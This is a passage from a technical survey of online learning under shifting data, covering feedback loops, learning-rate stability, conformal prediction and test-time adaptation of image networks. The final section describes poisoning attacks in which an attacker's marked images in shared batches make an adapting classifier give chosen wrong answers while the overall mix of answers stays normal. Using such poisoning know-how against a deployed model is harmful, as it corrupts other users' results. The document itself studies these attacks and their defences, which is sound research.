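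A news feed that learns what share of its readers' clicks go to one topic can illustrate the case a = 1.2. Showing more of the topic attracts more clicks to it, and when the feed's estimate is θ percent, the share is −10 + 1.2θ percent, within the limits of 0% and 100%. An estimate of 50% is stable in that retraining leaves it unchanged. But every update moves the estimate further up if it starts at 51%, and further down if it starts at 49%. Going from 51% to above 90% takes 21 updates at γ = 1, 187 at γ = 0.1 and about 1,850 at γ = 0.01. No positive learning rate makes the estimate return to 50%, because 1 − γ(1 − a) is above one whenever a is above one.

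In this example, μ and β are both 1 and ε is the size of a, so the theorem requires a to be between −1 and 1. It excludes both a = −1.5 and a = 1.2 because its condition depends only on the strength of the reaction. Whether a lower learning rate can help depends on the direction of the reaction.

In practice, data also often reacts abruptly to model changes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that small changes in a model can cause jumps in the data when an operator acts only above a threshold. For example, a filter might block parcel emails when the estimated spam share exceeds 50%. If the actual share is 70% without blocking and 20% with it, no estimate is stable. At γ = 0.1 the estimate moves between about 47% and 52%, and at γ = 0.01 between about 49.7% and 50.2%. Slower updating shrinks the swings, but the filter keeps switching between blocking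 and not blocking.

### Deploying after every update or waiting

In 2020, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues distinguished updating a model from deploying it. Greedy deployment releases the model after every update. Lazy deployment makes several updates on data collected under the same released model before releasing the next one. They proved that both converge under conditions similar to those for full retraining, and that either can be faster, depending on how strongly the released model affects the data.

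In the one-number example, n updates at rate γ on data from one deployed model move the estimate a fraction 1 − (1 − γ)^n of the way to that data's mean. This fraction acts as the learning rate per deployment. With a = −1.5 and γ = 0.1, greedy deployment leaves 24% of the original distance after five updates. Lazy deployment with five updates per release leaves about 2% and uses one release instead of five.

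However, an operator who releases less often to be cautious can make the system diverge without changing γ. Fifteen updates per release have a combined rate of 0.79, just below the stability limit of 0.8, but sixteen have a rate of 0.81, which exceeds it. Releasing often is also risky if users react slowly. If the data reflects the model from ten updates ago, the highest stable γ under greedy deployment falls from 0.8 to about 0.18.

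Sampling noise also matters more when the loop is close to its stability limit. For several models that retrain and affect one another, *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) shows that errors of up to η in each round leave a lasting error of up to η/(1 − c), where c is the factor by which a round shrinks the distance from the stable point. A one-point error in each round can therefore leave a lasting error of two points at c = 0.5 and ten at c = 0.9. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reduces this noise by averaging the models from later rounds, after the starting model's influence has had time to fade.

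### When a stable result is a poor one

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model. Suppose a filter predicts that a parcel email is spam with probability θ, and the true probability is 0.2 + 0.6θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.5, where the prediction is right on average and the mean squared error per email is 0.25. If the filter always predicted zero, only 20% of the emails would be spam and the error would be 0.20. The stable model is less accurate because it makes the emails harder to predict. Slower updating would lead to the same stable model.

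Finding the best model requires knowing how the data reacts to the deployed model, and the same knowledge can stabilise a self-reinforcing loop. In the news feed, an operator who knew that a was above one could reverse the update, moving θ down when clicks exceeded the estimate, to return it to 50%. To learn a, the operator would have to deploy different estimates and measure the results.

Adding data that doesn't react to the model is simpler. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if only part of the data reacts, the convergence factor is multiplied by the fraction that does. If 40% of the news feed's training data came from readers who saw an unpersonalised feed, a would fall from 1.2 to 0.72 and every γ up to 1 would converge. The same share would change an a of −1.5 to −0.9, so full retraining would just converge. The stable estimate would also change, since the model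 would partly describe readers who never saw its recommendations.

### What slower updating can cure

Slower updating fixes overshoot, where a correction has the right direction but is too large or arrives too late. Delayed labels and the spammers who abandon parcel emails both cause this kind of instability, and a low enough γ stops it. If a loop reinforces its own errors, as in the news feed, or a lasting disturbance causes drift, as in the counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues, slower updating doesn't fix the problem and only gives the operator more time to notice it.

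The pattern of errors can help an operator tell overshoot, reinforcement and drift apart. Errors that keep changing sign suggest overshoot, and the operator can try a lower learning rate. Errors that grow in one direction suggest reinforcement, and the operator needs data from outside the loop. Drift may not appear in the errors until shortly before the system fails, so the operator also has to monitor the parameters.

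## Guarantees for learning systems with no known structure

The theorems in the preceding sections all assume something about the loss, the model or the data. The table lists the main assumptions and whether each holds for a deep network, which passes its input through several layers of weights.

| Assumption | What depends on it | In a deep network | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | Bounds on regret and tracking error | False | Updates can settle far from the best weights |
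| Bounded gradients and curvature | Regret bounds, safe learning rates | False unless the operator limits the weights | A rate that is safe at some weights diverges at others |
| Linear parameters | Stability proofs for adaptive controllers | False, except for the last layer | The update no longer cancels the effect of parameter errors |
| Known delay | The highest stable rate under late feedback | Can hold | The limit also depends on curvature, which changes as the network learns |
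| Bounded corruption | Limits on how far an attacker can move the system | Can hold | No general formula converts the corrupted share into a limit on the network's error |

The first three failures occur even in the smallest two-layer network. This network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and the result by a second weight w₂, so an input of 1 gives an output of w₁w₂. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

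The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of zero. If the loss were convex, every point between them would also have a loss of zero, but the midpoint (0, 0) has a loss of ½. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. Larger networks also have many equally good settings, because swapping two units in a layer along with their connections leaves the output unchanged.

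The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, which is unbounded. Near weights that fit perfectly (w₁w₂ = 1), updates are stable only if the learning rate γ is below 2/(w₁² + w₂²). This limit is 1 at (1, 1) but about 0.02 at (10, 0.1), although both give the same output. If feedback arrives ten updates late, the limits fall to about 0.075 and 0.0015. So even an operator who knows the exact delay can't choose one learning rate that is safe for all weights.

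Most stability proofs for adaptive controllers assume that the model is linear in its parameters. *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinear Adaptive Control and Prediction* (Boffi and Slotine, 2019) extends such proofs to some nonlinear models, but only under a convexity or monotonicity condition. The monotonicity condition requires a known weighted sum of the parameter errors whose sign is never opposite to that of the output error. A single unit whose output rises with a weighted sum of its inputs meets this condition, but the two-weight network does not. Its output rises from 0 to 1 whether both weights move from 0 to 1 or both move from 0 to −1, so no fixed weighted sum has the right sign in both cases.

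### False guarantees and unproved ones

If a guarantee's proof relies on a false assumption, the proof fails, but the guarantee may still be true. Showing that it is false for networks in general requires a counterexample. For example, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate on a convex loss with bounded slopes has average regret that falls to zero from any starting point. This guarantee fails for the two-weight network. If the network starts at (0, 0), it loses ½ in every round while the best fixed weights lose nothing, so its average regret stays at ½.

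Other guarantees may be true but have not been proved. If the two-weight network starts at (0.5, 0.5) with a small learning rate, it reaches a perfect setting. Large networks that start from random weights also often reach a low loss. But a claim about a particular network and data stream, such as "accuracy will stay above 90%", usually has neither a proof nor a counterexample. An operator can test the claim on past data, but the test covers only the kinds of shift in that data.

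The gap affects stability as well as accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that convexity ensures stability at all times, whereas continually trained deep networks tend to break down once their weights leave a benign region. Researchers have tried to recover a guarantee by restricting which weights change or by accepting a weaker one.

### Updating only a structured part

An engineer can train most of a network in advance, freeze that part, and update only the last layer. The frozen part converts each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the output is a weighted sum of those features. The output is still nonlinear in the input but linear in the weights that change, so squared error is convex in those weights and the stability proofs for linear parameters can apply.

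*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) uses this design to control a drone. It relies on the observations that aerodynamic forces in different winds share features and that a few coefficients can describe what is specific to each wind. A neural network learned the shared features from 12 minutes of flight data. In flight, the controller changes only the coefficients that combine them.

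In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 43.6 km/h, the controller kept the drone substantially closer to its path than state-of-the-art nonlinear and adaptive controllers did. The controller is also exponentially stable, meaning that errors shrink by at least a fixed factor per unit of time. This gives it some robustness, because a limited disturbance causes only a limited error.

The guarantee assumes that the features can describe the forces the drone will meet. Suppose the only features are a constant and the speed v, but the true drag is v². Over speeds from 0 to 1, the least-squares line is v − 1/6, with a largest error of 1/6. Over speeds from 0 to 2, the largest error of the least-squares line rises to 2/3. No choice of coefficients removes the error across either range. Fast updating can hide it by refitting the line to the current speed, but then the coefficients must change whenever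 the speed does. A damaged propeller could cause the same problem if the training flights included nothing like it. Omitted fast dynamics, which caused the failures in the counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues, would also need a separate proof.

Experiments with images suggest how much updating a classifier's last layer can compensate when a shift damages the features. In *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026) gradually changed the mix of noise, blur and similar distortions in a stream of images. The adaptive methods below received up to 15 labelled images at each of 1,000 steps. The table gives the average classification error over three runs.

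| Method | Handwritten digits | Photos, 10 classes | Photos, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 47.9% | 41.8% | 37.4% |
| Last layer only | 12.2% | 27.0% | 32.4% |
| Gradient descent on the last layer and some inner parameters | 4.5% | 22.4% | 33.2% |

Updating the last layer reduced the error on all three datasets. Gradient descent that could also adjust parameters inside the network did better on digits and 10-class photos, probably because it could partly repair the features. But the last-layer method also used a different update rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting those inner parameters. On 100-class photos, the gap between the two methods was well within the variation between runs.

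### Guaranteeing the miss rate

An operator can also leave the network's predictions unchanged and add a layer of software that has its own guarantee. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and aims to include the right answer a chosen share of the time. A spam filter using it would give each email one of four sets: spam, genuine, both or neither. The filter scores how badly each label fits the email and includes those that score below a cut-off based on past emails.

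The standard version requires past and future data to follow the same pattern. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès removed this requirement with adaptive conformal inference. Let α be the target miss rate, say 10%. In round t, the system chooses its cut-off for a working miss rate α_t. It then learns the right answer and updates:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged, while a hit raises α_t slightly. With a target miss rate of 10%, nine hits cancel one miss.

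After T rounds, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

In the proof, adding up the updates shows that the miss rate minus the target equals (α₁ − α_(T+1))/(Tγ). If α_t falls below 0, the system includes every answer and can't miss, so α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the system includes no answers and must miss, so α_t falls. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives the bound. The argument doesn't depend on the network, its loss or the way the data changes.

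The table shows this calculation for 2,000 rounds with α₁ = 0.1. The last column is for any 100 consecutive rounds and follows from the same argument, except that α_t can start anywhere in its range.

| Learning rate (γ) | Largest difference over 2,000 rounds | Possible miss rate for a 10% target | Largest difference over any 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.05 points | 0.95% to 19.05% | No useful limit |
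| 0.05 | 0.95 points | 9.05% to 10.95% | 22 points |
| 1 | 0.095 points | 9.905% to 10.095% | 3 points |

The bound always improves as γ rises because it doesn't depend on the size of the sets. At γ = 1, a single miss lowers α_t by 0.9, usually to below zero, and the filter may then output "both" for several emails in a row. A filter could even achieve a miss rate of exactly 10% with useless outputs, by giving "both" nine times and "neither" the tenth time, whatever the emails contain. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar trivial predictor that switches between an infinite interval and an empty one in a fixed pattern.

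The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so the misses could all fall on parcel emails or on the days after a shift. The system counts misses using the labels it receives. If spammers file false reports, it can meet its target on those labels while missing the true labels far more often.

Scoring the size of the prediction sets helps to rule out useless ones. Suppose the system predicts a number and gives an interval of radius r around it, when a radius of r* would have been just enough to include the true value. The pinball loss adds α for each unit by which r is too large and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too small. With a target miss rate of 10%, these weights are 0.1 and 0.9. An infinite interval never misses, but its pinball loss is infinite.

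Adaptive conformal inference is essentially gradient descent on the pinball loss with a constant step size γ, so choosing γ means trading lag against noise. Later methods make this choice easier. Gibbs and Candès (2022) proposed running several values of γ in parallel and giving more weight to those with low recent pinball loss. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm with low interval regret, which controls errors over shorter periods as well as over the whole stream.

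Zhang and colleagues' algorithm adjusts its steps to past gradients and doesn't need the largest necessary radius in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they estimate that for a 10% target it needs about a tenth as many rounds as gradient descent to guarantee the same accuracy in the miss rate. The algorithm can discount old data, but the operator still has to choose how fast.

All these methods choose the best interval around the network's prediction, so they can't make a poor prediction accurate. If the network adapts too slowly to a shift, the intervals should widen, so an operator can monitor their width for a warning that the network needs retraining.

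### Selecting among memory lengths

Baby, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, treat the network and its training method as a black box and choose only how much history to use. Their method wraps around any learner that receives labelled data in rounds:

1. Divide time into blocks of many lengths, and start a new copy of the learner at the beginning of each block. Add a second series of blocks that begin halfway through the ordinary ones.
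2. After each round, train the active copies on part of the new data and hold back the rest for testing.
3. Estimate each copy's current accuracy on the held-back data. Start with the latest round and keep doubling the test window for as long as the shorter and longer windows give similar results.
4. Average the copies' outputs, weighted by estimated accuracy. If the best single copy scores at least as well as the average, use that copy instead.

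SAMUEL, Lu and colleagues' method, also starts learners on blocks of different lengths. The staggered blocks fix a weakness in such schemes. Suppose the data changes at round 3 of 16 and it is now round 9. Every active ordinary block either began in round 1, and so includes old data, or is only starting now. The learner on a staggered block that began in round 5 has seen only new data, covering four of the six rounds since the change.

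Baby and colleagues prove that, if the data changes and then stays the same, at least one active copy has trained only on data from after the change, and on at least a quarter of it. For problems with two classes, they also prove that the chosen model is probably almost as accurate as the best one available. The gap in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mr), where m is the number of held-back examples per round and r is the number of rounds since the change. With m = 100 and r = 25, the gap is 2 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

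Neither proof needs a convex loss. The theorems guarantee a good choice of memory length relative to the best available copy of the network, but even that copy may be poor if the network trains badly.

The constants are also large. The published threshold for "similar results" in step 3 depends on the number of held-back examples, the number of rounds and the allowed chance of failure. For 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, it falls below 10 percentage points only once the shorter window holds about 355,000 examples. With much less data, the test would treat almost any change as noise and keep averaging in results from before the shift. An operator with a smaller dataset would need a lower threshold, and the proof would then no longer hold.

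The experiments used satellite images, news headlines and research papers whose content had changed over the years. Baby and colleagues applied a wrapper to five training methods and measured the change in average accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | Change with the new wrapper (points) | Change with an earlier wrapper (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | +0.55 to +3.24 | −6.16 to −2.98 |
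| News headlines | +0.70 to +1.10 | −0.70 to +0.71 |
| Research papers | +0.13 to +1.67 | −3.97 to −1.16 |

The new wrapper improved all 15 averages. The earlier wrapper, Strongly Adaptive Online Learning from 2015, lowered 12 of them even though it also has a guarantee. Baby and colleagues attribute the drops to copies that had seen too little recent data.

The gains are modest, and accuracy sometimes fell just after an abrupt change because the weights still reflected the previous round. A stream of 1,000 rounds needs up to about 20 copies of the network, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a very large model. The wrapper also tests its copies on held-back data from the same stream. If an attacker supplies 5% of the labels, about 5% of the test labels will also be false, and the wrapper will favour copies that have learned the false pattern.

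### Weaker targets for the whole network

If every weight has to change, researchers can still prove guarantees for a less demanding target. One such target is Fahrbach and colleagues' gradient-based regret, which sums the squared length of the loss gradient at the current weights over all rounds.

The two-weight network at (0, 0) has zero regret by this measure, even though its loss stays at ½ forever. In practice, random noise in the updates would soon move it away from that point, but noise doesn't reliably get a network out of a poor local minimum.

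Minimising their bound one step at a time gives a recommended learning rate of

γ* = (B/(Lσ²)) × (√(b² + 2bσ²/B) − b)

where B is the number of examples per update, σ² is the noise in the slope from one example and L limits how fast the slope can change. The quantity b is L times the sum of the current loss and the size of the shift. With L = 1 and σ²/B = 1, the rate is 0.13 at b = 0.01, 0.36 at b = 0.1 and 0.73 at b = 1.

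This rule doesn't distinguish loss that learning could reduce from loss that it couldn't. If the labels are fair coin flips, for example, the best possible cross-entropy loss is about 0.69. Even if the data never shifts, the formula then gives a rate of about 0.67, close to the maximum of 1, although there is nothing to learn. By contrast, the schedule for linear regression lowers the rate towards zero when nothing shifts.

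The theorem also measures a shift by the largest change in loss over all possible weights. If the correct output of the two-weight network moves from 1 to 1.1, the loss changes by |0.1w₁w₂ − 0.105|, which has no upper limit. The guarantee therefore gives no finite bound for this network unless the operator keeps the weights within a fixed range.

Linearisation instead keeps the strong theorems but limits how far the network's weights can move. A network's output near its starting weights is approximately its initial output plus a weighted sum of the changes in the weights. This approximation is linear in the weights, so the theorems for convex losses apply to it. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that the approximation stays accurate throughout training for extremely wide networks with suitable scaling, because each weight barely moves.

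In the two-weight network, the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the target moves further. Around (1, 1), the approximate output is w₁ + w₂ − 1. If the target moves from 1 to 1.1, the linear solution is (1.05, 1.05), and the real output is 1.1025, which is almost right. If the target moves to 4, the linear solution is (2.5, 2.5), and the real output is 6.25 instead of 4. Steady drift will eventually take the network out of the region where the approximation works. The operator could make a new approximation at each step, but ordinary gradient descent already does this, and the original guarantee doesn't cover a sequence of changing approximations.

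### Structure learned in advance

A fixed set of features can be too restrictive, but updating every weight gives no strong guarantee. Gerson and colleagues try to learn a suitable structure from examples of past shifts. Their method, AURA, represents the network's adjustable weights with a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state. For the image classifiers, the latent state had 256 or 500 numbers.

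Before deployment, AURA trains on many labelled sequences in which the data changes over time. It learns how to convert the latent state into weights and how that state usually changes. During deployment, it adjusts the state after each labelled example with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

For a single number, a Kalman filter is the running example with a learning rate that it calculates itself:

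γ = P/(P + R)

P is the filter's uncertainty about its estimate, and R is the variance of the noise in an observation. P grows by a fixed amount Q at each step, because the target may have moved, and shrinks after each observation. If Q is small compared with R, the rate γ settles near √(Q/R), which is also the best rate for a target that follows a random walk.

This learning rate depends on how much movement the filter is set up to track, and a surprising observation doesn't raise it. A filter built for gradual drift therefore corrects a sudden jump at the pace suited to gradual drift. In AURA, the size of the corrections also depends on the network's slope, but the method has no step for detecting jumps.

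Under gradual shifts, AURA did better than the updating methods in the earlier table. With 15 labelled images per step, its errors were 1.6% on digits, 14.3% on 10-class photos and 26.7% on 100-class photos. AURA relied on its training in advance. In a separate test on radio receivers at the same signal strength, it misread fewer than 1% of bits with this training and between 14% and 19% without it.

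Gerson and colleagues tested whether the learned structure still worked after an abrupt shift. They trained AURA only on gradual changes, then tested it on photos from 10 classes that switched suddenly to one of five distortions, such as fog or heavy pixelation. The main experiments used six other distortions. AURA received 15 labelled images per update. The table gives the average error for two ways of converting the latent state into weights.

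| Conversion | Just after the shift | After 10 updates | After 20 updates | After 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46.0% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.4% |
| Nonlinear | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |

Most of the recovery happened within ten updates, or 150 labelled images, so the learned structure doesn't prevent a network from recovering after a jump. But the test included no other methods, such as plain gradient descent with the same labels, so it can't show whether the structure made the recovery faster.

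Two tests of transfer compare AURA with other methods, though neither involves a sudden jump. When the distortions in deployment were of a different type from those in training, AURA's error was 10.0%, compared with 12.3% for updating the last layer, 16.2% for gradient descent, and 9.9% for a method that used batches of unlabelled images. In the radio experiments, AURA clearly outperformed its rivals when the same simulator produced the training and test signals, but was only about as good as the best of them when the test signals came from a different simulator. Some of the structure carries over to new conditions, but AURA can lose its advantage over other methods.

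Gerson and colleagues prove that a small change in the data causes only a small change in AURA's best latent state, but the proof assumes that the loss pulls the weights towards a single best setting from any starting point. The two-weight network violates this assumption at (0, 0), where there is no pull. They present the result as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for deep networks. They expect AURA to suit gradual change best. For abrupt shifts, they suggest detecting the shift, resetting the latent state or temporarily raising the filter's uncertainty.

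In the one-number filter with R = 1, increasing the uncertainty P from 0.01 to 1 raises the learning rate from about 0.01 to 0.5. The filter would then catch up with a real jump almost at once, but an attacker who could imitate a jump could move the filter's estimate just as quickly. An operator would therefore need some trusted labels to confirm the shift before raising the rate.

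## Laboratory experiments on networks that adapt during use

AURA and the wrapper of Baby and colleagues both learn from labelled examples, but in everyday use labels often arrive late or never. Test-time adaptation updates a trained network from the unlabelled inputs it receives. In experiments it has recovered much of the accuracy lost to a shift, but it has also left networks less accurate than they would have been without updates.

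### How Tent adapts without labels

Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues introduced Tent in 2021, and many later methods build on it. It relies on batch-normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. Such a layer takes one feature across a batch of images, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a scale and adds a shift. As Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) describe in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Tent changes only the parameters of these layers. For every batch it works as follows:

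1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each feature from the current batch, instead of using the values stored during training.
2. Calculate the network's probability for each class and each image.
3. Measure the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure and zero when it gives one class a probability of 100%.
4. Change the scales and shifts by one gradient step that lowers the average entropy.

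The first step alone can undo a simple corruption. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear photos, and fog changes these to 3 and 1. If the feature has a value of 4 in a foggy photo, the layer would output (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5 with the stored mean and standard deviation, a below-average result. With the mean and standard deviation of the foggy batch, it outputs (4 − 3)/1 = 1, as it would for the same scene on a clear day.

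Lowering the entropy of the network's predictions helps if the network already classifies most images correctly. Images of the same class tend to have similar features, and the predictions are least confident for images near the boundary between two classes. An update that raises this confidence moves the boundary away from those images, often into the gap between the classes.

### How the same objective leads to collapse

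Entropy measures a network's confidence, not its accuracy. A network that labels every image a dog with 100% probability has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

A small spam filter shows how adaptation can lead there. The filter gives each email a score z and converts it to a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Half the emails are spam with a score of 1, and half are genuine with a score of −1, so the filter is right every time and about 73% sure. The system can change only a shift that it adds to every score. A gradient step on the entropy changes this shift by

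γ × (average of z × p × (1 − p))

Spam emails push the shift up and genuine emails push it down, so the two cancel. If a change in wording raises every score by 0.1, spam pushes slightly harder than genuine mail, and the offset grows by about 10.6% × γ with each update. The offset passes 1 after about 23 updates at γ = 1 and about 220 at γ = 0.1. From then on, the filter classifies every email as spam, and further updates only increase its confidence.

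If the scores start at 3 and −3, which means the filter is about 95% sure, the same offset shrinks back to zero. The dividing line is a score of about 1.54, or 82% confidence. Below that line, the filter collapses at any positive learning rate, and a lower rate only delays the collapse, as with the news feed that reinforced its own errors. The figure doesn't apply to real networks, which have many classes, and Tent also changes the scales. But the example suggests why a method that helps under mild corruption can ruin the network under severe corruption.

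### The corrupted-image benchmarks

Most experiments use photos that researchers corrupted with software. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the standard collections of these photos in 2019. The collections include 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The network receives only the images, and the researchers use the labels only to measure its accuracy.

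The original tests showed each corruption too briefly for many methods to collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) therefore used several longer streams. The main one, Continually Changing Corruptions, blends each corruption gradually into the next. It has easy, medium and hard levels, each with three orders of corruption and three speeds of change. Another repeats four severe corruptions 20 times to test whether a network benefits from earlier exposure to them.

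These benchmarks change P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not P(y|x), the right answer for a given input, so a blurred photo of a dog is still labelled "dog". A method that does well on them might fail on parcel emails that used to be spam and are now genuine, because nothing in an unlabelled email shows that the correct label has changed. The images also don't change in response to the network's outputs, as spammers' emails do. Most tests show all classes equally often and in random order, though Lim and colleagues also tried streams in which images of the same class arrive close together.

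### Long runs and periodic resets

In 2023, Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation on long streams and found that their deliberately simple baseline, RDumb, matched or beat more elaborate methods. RDumb restores all the original weights after every 1,000 updates. Lim and colleagues reran RDumb with newer methods as the starting point. The table gives accuracy for a standard image network with 1,000 classes, averaged over the nine variations at each level.

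| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA, no resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, adaptive partial resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, adaptive partial resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

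ETA lowers entropy as Tent does, but skips images that are unlikely to help. On the hard stream, its accuracy was lower than with no adaptation and close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Periodic resets prevented this collapse and doubled its accuracy on the medium stream. ROID continually mixes the original weights back into the current ones, much like parameter leakage in control engineering. Resets helped it only on the hard stream and slightly lowered its accuracy on the other two.

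The adaptive method of Lim and colleagues resets only when the network seems close to collapse. For each batch, it measures how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes and resets when this concentration rises above its running average. It starts by restoring the layers nearest the output, because errors from wrong labels tend to appear there first, and restores more layers when the concentration is further above the average. It also pulls weights that mattered on earlier corruptions towards their past averages.

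Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% gain on the hard stream, which is the relative increase in accuracy from 15.4% to 22.2%. Even at 22.2%, the network gets almost four out of five images wrong. They also chose the method's settings using part of a hard stream, so the largest gain comes from the kind of data they tuned it on. On the easy and medium streams, adaptive resets beat periodic ones by 1.7 to 2.8 points.

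Periodic resets do worse when shifts are irregular or recurring. When each corruption lasted a random 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, ROID's accuracy on a hard stream was 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with periodic resets and 21.6% with adaptive ones. On the repeating stream, periodic resets discarded anything the network had learned about a corruption before it returned. Accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the twentieth, while with adaptive resets it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

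Both the timing and the extent of the resets seem to matter. Replacing the adaptive timing with a fixed interval of 20,000 updates lowered accuracy on the hard stream from 21.4% to 17.2%, and resetting every layer instead of some lowered it to 16.0%. The first comparison included only one fixed interval, so it doesn't show that adaptive timing beats the best fixed schedule.

No method was best in every test. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the no-reset method REM reached 66.2% accuracy on the easy stream, compared with 61.5% for ROID with adaptive resets. On the hard stream, REM fell to 11.0%, below the 14.8% of a transformer that never adapted. An operator who expects only mild shifts would lose some accuracy by choosing ROID with adaptive resets, the safer method.

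### What a reset limits

A lower learning rate limits how far the network can move in one update, while periodic resets limit how far it can move in total. If each update moves the weights by at most γG, where γ is the learning rate and G is the largest possible gradient, then a full reset every N updates keeps the weights within NγG of their original values for as long as the system runs. Without resets, this bound grows with every update.

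In the small spam filter at γ = 0.1, the offset passes 1 after about 220 updates. With a reset every 100 updates, the offset grows from 0.1 to about 0.29 and then returns to 0.1, so the filter never collapses. At γ = 1, the filter would collapse long before the first reset. How far the offset grows between resets depends on the learning rate multiplied by the reset interval, so an operator who raises one has to lower the other to keep the same protection.

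RDumb returns the network to a checkpoint that engineers can test in advance. This discards the network's own mistakes, whereas the restarts of Besbes, Gur and Zeevi discard outdated data.

Partial resets weaken this guarantee. The layers nearest the input may go a long time without a reset, and Lim and colleagues' method pulls some weights towards their adapted values instead of the original ones. In their tests, accuracy held up over more than 100,000 batches, but the method sets no fixed limit on how far the weights can move in total. If someone manipulated the inputs, part of the effect could survive a partial reset.

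### Choosing the learning rate without labels

An operator who has labels can try several learning rates and keep the most accurate. Choosing the rate that gives the lowest entropy is an unreliable substitute when there are no labels, because a collapsed network has the lowest entropy of all. In the small spam filter, this method would select the rate that soonest makes the filter call every email spam.

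Concentration of the predictions in a few classes is a better warning sign. On a hard stream, Lim and colleagues found a correlation with an absolute value of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy. But an operator can't tell from concentration alone whether the network is collapsing or the inputs actually come from a few classes. Lim and colleagues argue that the difference matters little, because a very uneven batch produces a misleading update either way. In one test, lowering the threshold improved accuracy even though it caused more unnecessary resets.

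The measure is also sensitive to small changes in how it is calculated. The method averages the scores for each class over the batch and then converts the result to probabilities. Accuracy on the hard stream fell to 0.69% when each image's scores were converted to probabilities before averaging.

PALM, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2025, adjusts its own learning rates. In Lim and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 1.6% on the easy stream, compared with 33.9% for the network without adaptation. On the repeating stream, it averaged 30.7%, compared with 3.1% without adaptation. PALM also chooses which parameters to change, so these results can't show whether its learning rates caused the collapse on the easy stream, but they show that adjusting rates automatically doesn't always prevent collapse.

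Lim and colleagues reduced the batch size from 128 images to 16. Accuracy fell with smaller batches for all three methods they compared, but it fell least for adaptive resets. The experiment doesn't isolate update speed, because a smaller batch changes several things at once. The mean and standard deviation of each feature become noisier. If the learning rate stays the same, a batch of 16 also produces eight times as many updates per image as a batch of 128. A reset every 1,000 updates comes after 16,000 images instead of 128,000.

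An operator could label a small sample of recent inputs instead of guessing, as with the trusted labels that separate real drift from false reports. A few hundred labels would be enough to reveal a collapse, but not a difference of one or two points between learning rates.

### Poisoning a network that adapts

In a shared service, images from many users enter the same batch. The mean and standard deviation depend on all of them, so one user's images can change the predictions for another user's images.

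Tong Wu and colleagues published the first attacks on test-time adaptation in 2023, assuming that the attacker could see the network's current weights and the victims' images. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wu's team showed that a small fraction of malicious images in a batch could take over methods based on batch statistics or entropy. Later attacks, by Su and colleagues in 2024 and Rifat and colleagues in 2025, needed neither the current weights nor other users' images. These attacks made the network misclassify images broadly or across a whole class, and an operator might notice the sudden rise in one answer.

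Nguyen and Nguyen studied a more selective attack. The attacker chooses a visible or nearly invisible mark and tries to make the network give a chosen wrong answer only for images that carry it. The attacker knows the weights the network had at release, which are often public, but not the adaptation method, its settings, the current weights or anyone else's images. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 images.

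Depending on the mark and the adaptation method, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of marked images in a 10-class test, 67% to 93% in a 100-class test and 88% to 97% in a 1,000-class test. Without an attack, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer for less than 4% of marked images. The overall mix of answers stayed close to normal. Monitors that track other signals, such as the network's internal features, might still detect the attack, but Nguyen and Nguyen didn't test them.

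Half of all inputs is a very large share for an attacker to control on a busy service. When the share varied at random between 10% and 50%, the attack's success rate averaged about 60%, and when the share was usually near 10%, the rate averaged about 38%. The exact limit on how far an attacker can move a simple average doesn't apply to these networks.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested several defences on the 10-class images.

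| Defence | Success without it | Success with it |
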